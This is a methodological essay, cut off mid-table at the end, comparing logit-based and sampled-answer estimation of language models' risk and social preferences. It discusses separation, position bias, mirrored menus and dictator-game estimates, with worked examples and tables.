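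### Which menus determine the estimate

The two estimators weight the same menus differently. In the linear regression, a menu's weight grows with the sum of its squared payoff differences. This sum is 34 for Menu 1 and 160 for Menu 2, so Menu 2 counts nearly five times as much. The logit regression multiplies the sum by p(1 − p), which is largest near indifference. At w = 0.5 and κ = 1, one answer contributes 6.7 on Menu 1 and 2.8 on Menu 2.

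The difference in weighting affects only the precision of the estimates if the utility formula is correct, but if the formula is wrong, the two estimators can give different estimates for the same model, even with unlimited samples. In the earlier example, post-training doubled the gap on Menu 2, where keeping leaves the partner with nothing. The model's true gaps on the three menus are now 1, 8 and 1, and no single weight fits all three.

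| | Fitted κ | Fitted w | Fitted gap, Menu 1 | Fitted gap, Menu 2 | Fitted gap, Menu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the gaps | 2.58 | 0.44 | 1.40 | 7.95 | 0.80 |
| Logit regression, unlimited answers | 1.61 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 5.52 | 0.93 |

The linear regression fits the large gap on Menu 2 closely and the other two gaps poorly. The logit regression fits the other two closely but not the gap on Menu 2, because the probability of Share on that menu is above 0.99 whether the gap is 5.5 or 8. The estimated weights are similar, but the scale is 60 percent higher with the linear regression. A researcher who saw these two sets of estimates reported for two different models might wrongly conclude that one model chooses much more sharply than the other.

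A researcher can use the same weighting for both sources, so that any remaining difference between the two estimates comes from the data. The logit likelihood accepts fractions as well as binary choices, so the token probability of Share can replace the fraction of sampled answers that chose Share.

The example also shows that a high goodness of fit can be misleading. The linear regression explains more than 99 percent of the variation in the gaps (measured around zero), even though the model treats Menu 2 differently from the others. Large gaps dominate this measure, so looking at the residuals on near-indifferent menus separately is useful.

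### What the standard errors measure

For sampled answers, the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the researcher asked the same questions again and got different counts. For token scores, running the prompts again gives the same logits and the same estimate. The residuals therefore contain no sampling noise, so Buchanan and Foster use them to check the utility formula.

They still report standard errors for the estimates from token scores. These make sense as a measure of how much the estimates would vary across new menus drawn at random from the same population. But the D-optimal algorithm doesn't draw menus at random, so a different way of choosing menus can change the estimates by far more than their standard errors.

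Buchanan and Foster found such a movement in a robustness check, where they repeated the estimation with menus drawn at random from the same pool of portfolio pairs. For Qwen 3 14B, κ was 0.632 (standard error 0.006) on the D-optimal menus and 0.873 on the random ones. All seven open-weight models had a higher κ on the random menus, by 7 to 47 percent. Risk aversion changed by at most 12 percent in each of them.

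The quadratic utility function looks less successful under the same check. It explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the log-odds gaps on the D-optimal menus but only 48 to 71 percent on the random ones. Part of this drop occurs because menus with larger differences give any formula more variation to explain. The consistent rise in κ suggests there is also another cause. The logit gap may grow less than proportionally when the utility gap is large. If so, κ depends partly on the menus, while the preference parameter is more robust. I expect the same holds for payoff weights, but nobody seems to have checked.

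Sampled answers can have the opposite problem, a standard error that covers only sampling noise. If the formula predicts a probability of 0.6 for a menu and the true probability is 0.7, all twenty answers on that menu share the error, but the standard likelihood treats them as independent evidence about the parameters. Calculating the standard errors by menu instead of by answer (clustering) accounts for the shared error.

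It is unclear how consistently Buchanan and Foster dealt with this. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-4o have almost the same κ (0.393 and 0.381) and the same planned number of queries, but their standard errors are 0.006 and 0.046. The paper mentions two ways to calculate standard errors for sampled choices, which may explain the difference.

### Separation and what to do about it

Separation occurs when some payoff weight predicts every sampled answer correctly. Suppose a model has w = 0.5 and κ = 10, and we add a Menu 4 with Keep at (14, 4) and Share at (8, 8), where the model should share only if w is above 0.6. The log-odds of Share are 10 on Menu 1, 40 on Menu 2 and −10 on Menu 4. If we sample twenty answers on each menu, they will almost certainly all be Share on Menus 1 and 2 and all be Keep on Menu 4.

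With any weight between 0.375 and 0.6, the random-utility model predicts these sixty answers, and raising κ always makes them more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising with κ and never reaches a maximum. The answers also can't narrow the weight any further than that range. Token scores don't have this problem, because the gaps of 10, 40 and −10 are finite, and the linear regression returns w = 0.5 and κ = 10.

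Separation has prevented estimation in several studies. When Reusens and colleagues described the hotel guest as a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, so they could not fit a logit model. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026), language models chose between software tools with slightly different descriptions. When the task was to create an issue, two of the five models always chose a tool with the more common parameter format, so the effect of the format had no finite estimate. For a third model, GPT-5.4 mini, the software returned an estimate of 16.23, but its confidence interval included zero. A very large coefficient with a very large standard error is a typical sign of nearly separated data.

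Sampling at temperature 0 makes separation more likely. Reusens and colleagues used this setting for their main results, so each answer showed only which option the model preferred. If a utility formula predicted every answer correctly, the estimation would fail. A finite estimate at temperature 0 therefore exists only when the formula mispredicts some answers, and κ then measures how often and how badly it does so. This κ is not comparable with one estimated from answers at temperature 1.

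One remedy is penalised likelihood, which subtracts a penalty for large slopes from the log-likelihood. This always produces finite estimates, but they can be nonsense. Suppose the researcher has only Menus 1 and 2, with twenty Share answers on each, and penalises the sum of the squared slopes. The penalised slopes are a positive combination of the payoff differences on the two menus. Sharing costs the chooser money on both menus, so the slope on the chooser's own payoff is negative. The estimated payoff weight lies between 1.5 and 2.5, which would mean the model dislikes having money, although the data are consistent with any weight above 0.375.

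Restricting w to a sensible range and regularising κ separately is safer. Abels and colleagues do this with Bayesian priors, probability distributions that describe what the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. They give all payoff weights from 0 to 1 the same prior probability. With twenty Share answers on Menus 1 and 2, a prior like this produces a posterior distribution spread over most of the range from 0.375 to 1. This wide spread shows that the answers have set only a lower limit on w.

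Their prior on the scale matters more. It favours scales at which choices follow utility closely, and for a model that cares only about money, it puts about 95 percent of its probability on scales above one logit per token of payoff (tokens are the currency of the games). The prior has little effect when there are many informative answers, but it largely determines the estimated scale when the data are separated. A researcher should repeat the estimation with a different prior and report κ only if it hardly changes.

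Abels and colleagues also allow for lapses, answers that ignore the payoffs altogether. With a lapse rate of ε, the probability of Share on a two-option menu becomes

P(Share) = (1 − ε) × p + ε/2

Leaving lapses out of the model can bias the estimated weight, as in the earlier example where one random answer in ten raised it from 0.50 to 0.63. Lapses and a low κ both make choices less predictable, so separating them requires menus with large utility gaps, where only a lapse would produce the less attractive option. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 of their 500 scenarios per game ten times for this purpose, and they caution that their method can't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision errors.

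Penalties and priors add no information about the model's choices. If the budget allows, it is better to ask the model about menus with switching points between the known limits, here 0.375 and 0.6, until its answers become mixed.

### Risk preferences of twelve models

Buchanan and Foster used both estimators in their main experiment, but on different models. They read the logits of seven open-weight models on up to 680 menus, and sampled five closed models 20 times on each of 400 menus. They also presented every menu to both groups of models with the labels swapped. The scale κ is in logits per percentage point of expected return. The last column shows how stable the choices were when a third option was available.

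| Model | Data | κ | Risk aversion | Fit | Stability with a third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.977 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.936 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.889 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.911 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.939 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.897 | 0.824 |
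| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.886 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Samples | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.886 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4o mini | Samples | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.750 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Samples | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | Samples | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.822 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Samples | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.425 | 0.503 |

All twelve models were risk averse. The estimates of risk aversion differ by a factor of almost four, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3, while the scale differs by a factor of nearly forty. The models with sampled answers all fall within the range of the others on both measures.

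The table can't show whether the data source affects the estimates. The median κ is 0.393 for the sampled models and 0.249 for the ones read by logits, but this gap could be due to differences in the models, the sets of menus or the weighting. The fit columns are not comparable, since the logit fits use an ordinary R² and the sample fits use a likelihood-based pseudo-R², which stays below 1 even for a perfect formula because individual answers are random. Sampling one of the open-weight models twenty times per menu and fitting both regressions would settle the question and would take little compute.

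### Recovering a known preference

Buchanan and Foster tested the logit estimator on the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned towards chosen levels of risk aversion. In fine-tuning, they adjusted the model to bring its log-odds gap on each training menu closer to the gap that the target utility function implies. They then estimated risk aversion on menus that the model had not seen in training.

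| Target risk aversion | Estimate | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.999 |
| 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.000017 | 0.994 |

The estimates are close to the targets in practical terms. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but neither does, because each estimate is about four of their own standard errors away from its target. Part of the error may come from the training, which doesn't necessarily reach its target exactly.

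The utility formula used in the regression also generated the training data, so the check shows that the regression recovers a preference when the formula is right. It doesn't show that the formula describes models without this training. The check also didn't test the sampled-answer estimator, although the trained models would be ideal for that. In a similar experiment with payoffs, researchers could train a model towards w = 0.3 and then estimate the weight from both its logits and its sampled answers.

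### When a third option changes the odds

The random-utility model implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. A researcher could test this by adding a third option to Menu 1 that gives the chooser 6 and the partner 1. This option is worse for both parties than either Keep or Share, and the model predicts that the log-odds gap between Keep and Share will stay at 1. If the gap rose to 2, the weight estimated from Menu 1 at κ = 1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.63.

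Within a single prompt, softmax guarantees this independence, because the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on those options' logits. Adding a third option can break it only if the change to the prompt alters the difference between the first two logits. Adding an option therefore tests whether the utilities are stable when the prompt changes.

In Buchanan and Foster's test, the third option was the inferior portfolio described earlier. If D is the change in the log-odds gap between the original two, their index is

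2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The measure falls from 1 towards 0 as the change grows. Its average ranges from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, when one portfolio was better on both counts, every model always gave it the higher probability. Rankings also rarely formed cycles (Claude 4.5 Haiku had the most, with 14 percent of the relevant comparisons inconsistent). So the models have fairly stable rankings, but the strength of their preferences depends on the menu.

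The index exaggerates the differences between models because D is in logits, and models with a high κ already have larger gaps. Dividing by κ converts the change into percentage points of expected return. If each average reflects a single typical change, Gemma 4's score corresponds to 2.7 logits, or about 1.8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's much better score corresponds to 0.16 logits, but about 4 percentage points. On this rough calculation, Gemma 4 has the worst score but the smallest instability in utility of the seven open-weight models. A study of payoff weights should report the change in the same units as the payoffs.

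Sampling noise also lowers the index. Even if the true odds never changed, two estimates from separate samples would differ somewhat, and any difference counts as a violation. With 50 answers to each presentation of a menu like Menu 1, a perfectly stable model would score only about 0.87. This effect is too small to explain GPT-4o's score of 0.30, but it makes comparisons unreliable between sampled models and models whose probabilities are read from logits.

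The problem can occur even with a close fit on two-option menus. In an earlier version of the fine-tuning, Buchanan and Foster mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the target gaps between two portfolios. The quadratic formula then explained more than 99.7 percent of the variation in the gaps, but the index was only 0.59 for the higher target and 0.36 for the lower one, well below the untrained model's 0.92. It rose to 0.80 and 0.95 after they added training examples with a third option. An estimated payoff weight may likewise describe choices between two divisions almost perfectly and still fail to predict the model's choices among three.

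## Position bias and how each data source corrects it

Language models often favour an option because of its place on the menu or its letter, whatever the option contains. This position bias acts like a number b that adds to the log-odds of the first label, A, over B. If g is the true gap in favour of Share, the log-odds of A over B are

b − g when Keep is option A

b + g when Share is option A

If the model with w = 0.5 and κ = 1, whose true gap on Menu 1 is 1, has a bias of 3 towards A, it shares 12 percent of the time when Keep is A and 98 percent when Share is A. A researcher who knew that κ = 1 but tried only one order would estimate a payoff weight of 0.125 from the first order or 0.875 from the second.

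Both data sources therefore need mirrored menus, which show the same two options with the labels exchanged. The method for combining the two orders differs between token scores and sampled answers.

### Letters and places

Mirroring a menu moves Share from the second position to the first and also changes its letter from B to A. The bias b is therefore the sum of a preference for a letter and a preference for a position, and mirroring can't separate the two.

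Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place in five decision models, which score a fixed list of options instead of writing text. On questions that contrast poor and rich people, they first exchanged only the letters, then only the answer texts, which changes both the letter and the place of each answer. For a model called Clef, exchanging the letters changed 7.5 percent of the choices and exchanging the texts changed 9.5 percent, so most of its instability seems to come from the letters. For Laya, the figures were 8.7 and 28.8 percent, so the place matters more.

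Evidence on ordinary language models is divided too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work in which the letters mattered more than the order. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference in their results, though they give no figures.

To separate the two effects on a money menu, a researcher needs four presentations, including two where B comes before A. Suppose the bias of 3 consists of 2 for the letter A and 1 for first place. The log-odds of Share on Menu 1 are then as follows:

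| Share's letter | Share's place | Log-odds of Share |
|---|---|---|
| B | Second | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 |
| A | First | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| A | Second | 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 |
| B | First | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |

The first two rows average to the true gap of 1, and so do the last two. The ordinary mirrored menu is therefore enough to estimate the payoff weight, and the extra presentations are worth running only if the source of the bias is also of interest.

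### Correcting token scores

With token scores, Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the A-minus-B gap on a menu and the same gap on its mirror:

Δz = ½ × (gap on the menu − gap on its mirror)

If Share is A on the menu and B on the mirror, half the difference between the two gaps is ½ × [(b + g) − (b − g)], which equals g. Subtracting cancels the bias b, which has the same sign in both orders, and leaves the preference g, which changes sign. Half the sum of the two gaps gives b.

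| | Menu 1 | Menu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A-minus-B gap with Share as A | 4 | 7 |
| A-minus-B gap with Keep as A | 2 | −1 |
| Half the difference (true gap) | 1 | 4 |
| Half the sum (bias) | 3 | 3 |

The correction is exact and requires one more forward pass per menu. It is applied to each menu separately, so the bias may be 3 on Menu 1 and 1 on Menu 2 without affecting either gap.

Taking half the difference between the two orders fails if the bias depends on which option comes first. Suppose Keep gains 3 from being A but Share gains only 1, perhaps because a large first number draws attention. The A-minus-B gap on Menu 1 is then 2 in both orders, so half the difference is 0, and the estimated weight at κ = 1 is 0.375 instead of 0.50. No analysis of the two orders can detect this, because a model with no preference and a constant bias of 2 would produce the same scores. It is also unclear whether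 such a model has a preference that doesn't depend on order.

### Why averaged shares mislead

Asking half the questions in each order and pooling the sampled answers balances the design, but it doesn't recover the true gap, because the bias acts on log-odds and pooling averages probabilities.

In the running example, the probabilities of Share on Menu 1 are 0.12 and 0.98 in the two orders, which average to 0.55. On Menu 2 they are 0.73 and 0.999, which average to 0.87. The log-odds of these averages are 0.20 and 1.86, but the true gaps are 1 and 4. Solving κ(8w − 3) = 0.20 and κ(16w − 4) = 1.86 gives w = 0.41 and κ = 0.73. Collecting more answers does not remove the error in these estimates.

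The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of bias.

| Bias towards A | Log-odds of averaged share, Menu 1 | Log-odds of averaged share, Menu 2 | Fitted κ | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.58 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.86 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Averaging distorts the fitted weight as well as κ because it shrinks the two gaps by different factors. A bias of 3 is large enough to reverse Menu 1's true gap of 1 but not Menu 2's gap of 4, so averaging leaves a fifth of the first gap and nearly half of the second. The fitted weight therefore moves towards the point at which the model would be indifferent on the menu with the smaller gap, which is 0.375 for Menu 1. If the researcher replaced Menu 1 with Menu 4, where the true gap is −1 and the point of indifference is 0.6, the same bias would instead raise the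 fitted weight to 0.55.

Averages near one half are especially easy to misread. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to practically every pair, so it identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. These average to 0.50, which could be mistaken for having no opinion. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call such averages "pure averaging artifacts".

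A related method counts a pair of options as a tie when the two orders disagree. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) did this when it asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and it notes that ties pull a model's scores towards 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their answers when the order was reversed on nearly half of the decisive pairs, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 31B rarely did. The same underlying preferences would therefore look weaker in the first two models.

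Some researchers exclude pairs in which position determined the choice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts written by people and by models. Excluding these pairs changed the share of choices that went to model-written texts by 0.145 on average and by as much as 0.424. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between its own product descriptions and those written by people, position determined 72 percent of its choices. The share that went to its own descriptions was 0.63 with those choices included and 0.83 without them.

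Discarding pairs makes sense for finding which option wins among clear choices, but it would ruin an estimate of the payoff weight. In the running example, the model prefers A in both orders of Menu 1 and follows the payoffs on Menu 2, so the researcher would discard Menu 1. Menu 2 alone can't determine w and κ. In general, the discarded menus are the ones near indifference, which are the most informative about the weight.

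### Keeping the order in the data

The fix is to enter each order as a separate observation in the logit regression described earlier, with the choice of A as the outcome and the payoff differences calculated as A minus B. The differences change sign in the mirrored menu but the intercept, α, does not, so the regression can separate the bias from the preference. With enough answers from the running example, it returns α = 3, w = 0.5 and κ = 1. Buchanan and Foster's main text gives the formula for sampled choices without an intercept, but according to their appendix, the reported estimates include one. Anyone who copies the formula should add the intercept.

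A strong bias still makes the answers less informative. When Share is A on Menu 1, the model shares 98 percent of the time, so one more such answer adds little information. In large samples with equal numbers of answers for both orders of both menus, the researcher needs about six times as many answers with a bias of 3 as with no bias to estimate the gap on Menu 1 with the same precision.

Small samples can also fail to give finite estimates. With twenty answers per order on Menus 1 and 2, there is about a two in three chance that every answer on both menus is A when Share is A. The intercept and slopes can then grow together without limit, which is the separation problem again. Adding Menu 3 usually makes the estimates finite. Token scores avoid this problem.

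Researchers should also collect data for the two orders during the same period, in random sequence. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another run of the same comparison on the same day. If a researcher runs all the original menus first and the mirrored ones later, a shift like this could be mistaken for a preference about money.

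### More than two options

For longer menus, the conditional logit model extends the intercept to one term for each place. Adapted to payoffs, it is

P(option in place i) = exp(κV_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(κV_j + γ_j)

V_i is the utility of the option in place i, and γ_i is the advantage of that place over the last place, for which γ is zero. With two options, γ₁ is the intercept α.

Li, Qiao and Gao used this model in their 2026 study of how language models choose between software tools. Each comparison varied one feature, such as the tool's name or its parameter format, and the formula had one coefficient for that feature plus the place terms. They rotated the order of the tools so that each appeared in every place equally often. A three-option menu has six possible orders. Three rotations are enough if the effects add up, but the researcher needs all six orders if an option's appeal depends on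 which option is next to it.

A tool's position in the list often determined whether a model chose it. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, each of the five models chose the first-listed one in 92 to 100 percent of trials. Only strong preferences overcame this bias. When the tools differed in parameter format, GPT-5.4 mini chose its preferred format in 97 percent of trials and the first-listed tool in 51 percent.

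Qwen3.7-Plus always took the first of two order-placing tools, whichever feature varied. Each version of a feature came first half the time, so each was chosen half the time, and the fitted coefficients were close to zero. Li, Qiao and Gao rightly attribute this to separation by position rather than indifference. If a model always picked the first division of money, its payoff weight would be just as unknown, and sampling more answers at the same settings would help little. The token scores could still show whether the model's preference for A, the first option, is weaker when Keep is A than when Share is A.

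### Bias between identical options

The simplest test for position bias gives both labels the same content. Buchanan and Foster did this with all 170 of their portfolios and measured how evenly the probability was split:

symmetry = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The score, called the reflexivity index, is 1 when the two letters get equal probability and 0 when one letter gets all of it. When the options are identical, the log-odds gap between the letters is the bias b, so the score equals 2 / (1 + exp(|b|)). This function is convex in |b|, so converting an average score back into logits gives a lower limit on the average size of the bias. The last two columns show the bias on menus whose two portfolios differ. Positive numbers mean a bias towards A.

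| Model | Symmetry, identical options | Implied size of bias, identical options | Bias on estimation menus | Bias on random menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | at least 7.7 | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | at least 4.9 | 0.30 | −0.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | above 10 | −0.57 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | at least 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | at least 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
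| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | at least 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | at least 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The five models with sampled answers or hosted log-probabilities all scored between 0.000 and 0.072. For the sampled models, a low score means that nearly all twenty answers were the same letter, which sets only a lower limit on the bias. Sampling noise also lowers high scores, so a perfectly even-handed model would score only about 0.82 with twenty answers.

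Identical options are good for detecting a position bias, but the correction has to come from the mirror of each menu, because the size of the bias can differ between menus. In the table, Qwen 3 14B's bias is at least 7.7 logits between identical portfolios but averages only 1.38 on the estimation menus. Subtracting 7.7 on the estimation menus would replace a moderate bias towards A with a much larger one towards B.

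### Bias on real trade-offs

Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradicts the claim in their main text that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical, and that the bias therefore has no economic consequence. For each of the seven open-weight models, they took 180 menus of each of three types and counted how often the model favoured the same letter in both orders, which means that position had decided the choice.

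| Type of menu | Same letter in both orders | Average size of the gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal utility according to the fitted formula | 42% | 1.8 |

Position therefore decided about one in seven of the genuine trade-offs, the menus that determine the estimate of risk aversion. Across models, the rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemma 4 to 20 percent for Qwen 3 8B on these menus, and from 27 percent for Gemma 2 to 59 percent for Llama 3.1 70B on the equal-utility menus.

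The log-odds formula predicts this pattern, since position decides the more likely answer only when the bias is larger than the true gap. The bias can still be present on the one-sided menus, even though the figure there is zero percent. For example, with a true gap of 6, a bias of 3 would leave the ranking intact but change the log-odds from 3 in one order to 9 in the other. Researchers therefore need the correction to measure the strength of a model's preference, even if the model never reverses its choice.

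Dividing the position bias by κ changes how the models compare, as it does for the effect of a third option. On the estimation menus, Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest bias in logits, but that bias is equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of return, while Gemma 4's larger bias is equivalent to only 0.4 points.

### A bias that changes between menus

Using a single intercept means assuming that the bias is the same on every menu. Buchanan and Foster tested this assumption by drawing ten sets of random menus from their pool and sorting the menus into thirds by how difficult the choice should be. The difference between the thirds with the highest and lowest average bias ranged from 0.07 logits for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.90 for Gemma 2. Qwen 3 8B leaned towards A on the estimation menus but towards B in all ten random sets, so even the sign of its bias depended on the choice of menus. They conclude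 that their estimate of the bias is an average over the chosen menus, not a constant of the model.

For token scores, this variation is harmless as long as the bias is the same in both orders of a given menu. Taking half the difference between the scores in the two orders removes the bias from each menu. A linear regression on all the presentations with one intercept gives the same slopes, because reversing the order flips the sign of the payoff differences and the shared bias cancels out of the slopes.

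A logit regression on sampled answers doesn't have this protection, even with perfectly mirrored menus. Suppose the bias is 3 on Menu 1 and 1 on Menu 2, and the true gaps are still 1 and 4. With unlimited answers, a regression with one intercept gives an intercept of 2.81, a payoff weight of 0.43 and a scale of 1.97. The scale is almost twice the true value, whereas simple averaging in the earlier example made it too low. Half the difference between the token scores still gives the true values, w = 0.5 and κ = 1.

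The direct remedy is to give each menu its own intercept, which recovers the right values if there are enough answers. But this adds one parameter per menu, and a menu provides no usable information by itself if all twenty answers in either order are identical. With a few hundred menus, a reasonable compromise is to let the intercept depend on a few features, such as the size of the payoffs or how close the options are in fitted utility. If this noticeably changes the estimated weight, a single intercept was inadequate.

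### Whether reasoning removes the bias

When the models reasoned in writing, the bias grew in all four small open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested, though one might expect reasoning to make answers depend less on the option letters. The last two columns show the bias divided by the scale κ, to check whether it grew only because reasoning makes all gaps larger.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning | Size in points of return, without | Size in points of return, with |
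|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The bias also grew relative to the preference, so the higher scale can't explain the increase. In Qwen the bias also changed direction, but this is less striking because Qwen already favoured B on random menus without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may rationalise the bias instead of removing it, which is plausible but untested.

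Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Swapping two options changed 40 to 67 percent of its answers with thinking mode on and 18 to 27 percent with it off, depending on the category of question. On the question about stereotypical sentences, the model almost always answered yes with thinking on and leaned towards no with it off.

A study of exam questions suggests the opposite. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer in each of four positions in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed this gap in six of eight models, for example from 12.1 to 2.7 points in the largest Qwen 3 and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 points in GPT-5.2 and grew slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2, though a thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2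 showed less bias than the standard one.

The results may be compatible, because exam questions have right answers. Reasoning that reaches the right answer creates a large logit gap in its favour, and a bias of 2 or 3 logits can't overcome a gap of 10. GPT-5.2 or any other strong model could therefore have a substantial bias that doesn't show on questions it answers easily. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four hosted models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent, and ceiling effects hid it above that range. A choice between two reasonable divisions of money has no right answer, so reasoning may leave the options' logits close enough for even a small bias to decide the choice.

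In an older study, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of opinion questions ten times and found that written answers were more consistent than first-token choices in five of six models. The difference was largest for the smallest Llama 2 model, which also refused about half of the questions. A refusal counts as the same answer in every order, so refusals probably explain some of the written answers' consistency.

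Mirrored menus are at least as necessary for reasoned answers as for direct ones. The researcher should sample new reasoning texts for each order, estimate the log-odds for each order separately, and then combine the estimates. This applies to open-weight models too, because the token scores after a single reasoning text include any position bias that influenced the text. The log-odds for each order also may not equal a true gap plus a constant bias, so half the difference between them may not equal the true gap exactly.

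## How the data source changes the estimated payoff weights

Nobody seems to have estimated payoff weights, altruism or inequality aversion from both the token probabilities and the sampled answers of the same model. Buchanan and Foster used both kinds of data, but they estimated risk preferences and used different models for each kind. The effect of the data source on payoff weights therefore has to be inferred from studies that used only one kind of data and from the algebra of the two estimators.

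A direct comparison would need to estimate one open-weight model's payoff weights three times on the same menus, using token probabilities, sampled one-letter answers, and answers sampled after written reasoning. If the first two estimates differed by more than sampling error, that would suggest a problem with the fitting method or a mistake. The difference between the estimates from one-letter and reasoned answers would measure the effect of reasoning.

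### Dictator offers under three prompts

Cook and colleagues come closest to providing a large set of social-preference estimates. They collected about 120 dictator-game offers from each of ten open-weight models. Each offer was a decimal between 0 and 1 that gave the partner's share of the pot. The partner could refuse, but the model then kept the whole pot.

The prompts described the game from three perspectives. In the first-person prompt, the model divides the pot with the user. In the third-person prompt, the model is Player A and the money goes to Player B. In the adviser prompt, the model helps Player A decide. Some prompts also asked for a rationale. The table shows the average offers implied by the regressions, as a percentage of the pot, for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale. The last column shows the change in percentage points when the prompt asked for a rationale.

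| Model | Adviser | First person | Player A | Effect of a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 | −4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 | +1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 | +6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 | −2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 | −1 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 | 0 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 | 0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 | 0 |
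| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 | +3 |

The low offers in the adviser column are weaker evidence of selfishness than they look. That prompt includes the reminder that "Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points", so a model that recommends giving nothing may just be following instructions. The other two prompts don't state this aim, but Mistral Small 3.1's offers still differ between them, at 16 percent in one and 44 percent in the other. One difference is that the recipient is the user in the first-person prompt and a stranger in the third-person prompt.

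Changing the perspective of the prompt changed some models' offers by more than 40 points. Comparing token scores from one prompt with sampled answers from another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the prompts.

Asking for a rationale had little effect in this game. The change was statistically significant only for Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and in opposite directions. Asking for one had a much larger effect in one of the disguised versions of the game, where the user asks how large a discount to give an acquaintance who wants to buy some yen. OLMo 2 suggested about 39 percent without a rationale and 17 percent with one. The requested output format puts the rationale before the number, so a model that follows it writes its reasons before naming an amount.

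The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 also differ from the ordinary one mainly outside the Player A prompt. As advisers, they suggested 30 and 35 percent, while Phi 4 suggested 52 percent. This gap would be expected if reasoning helps a model act on the aim in the prompt, but the versions' different training could also explain it.

### Guilt and envy from the same offers

Cook and colleagues then fitted a Fehr-Schmidt utility function with Gumbel shocks. In their notation, offering a share p of the pot is worth

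v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α is the penalty for having more than the partner and β is the penalty for having less. This reverses the usual naming, in which α stands for envy and β for guilt. The multiplier on the shocks, λ, is 1/κ when payoffs are shares of the pot. The published estimates are natural logarithms, so a negative estimate means a parameter below 1, not a preference for inequality. The table converts them back and labels the parameters guilt and envy.

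| Model | Guilt | Envy | Guilt for the same fit with zero envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
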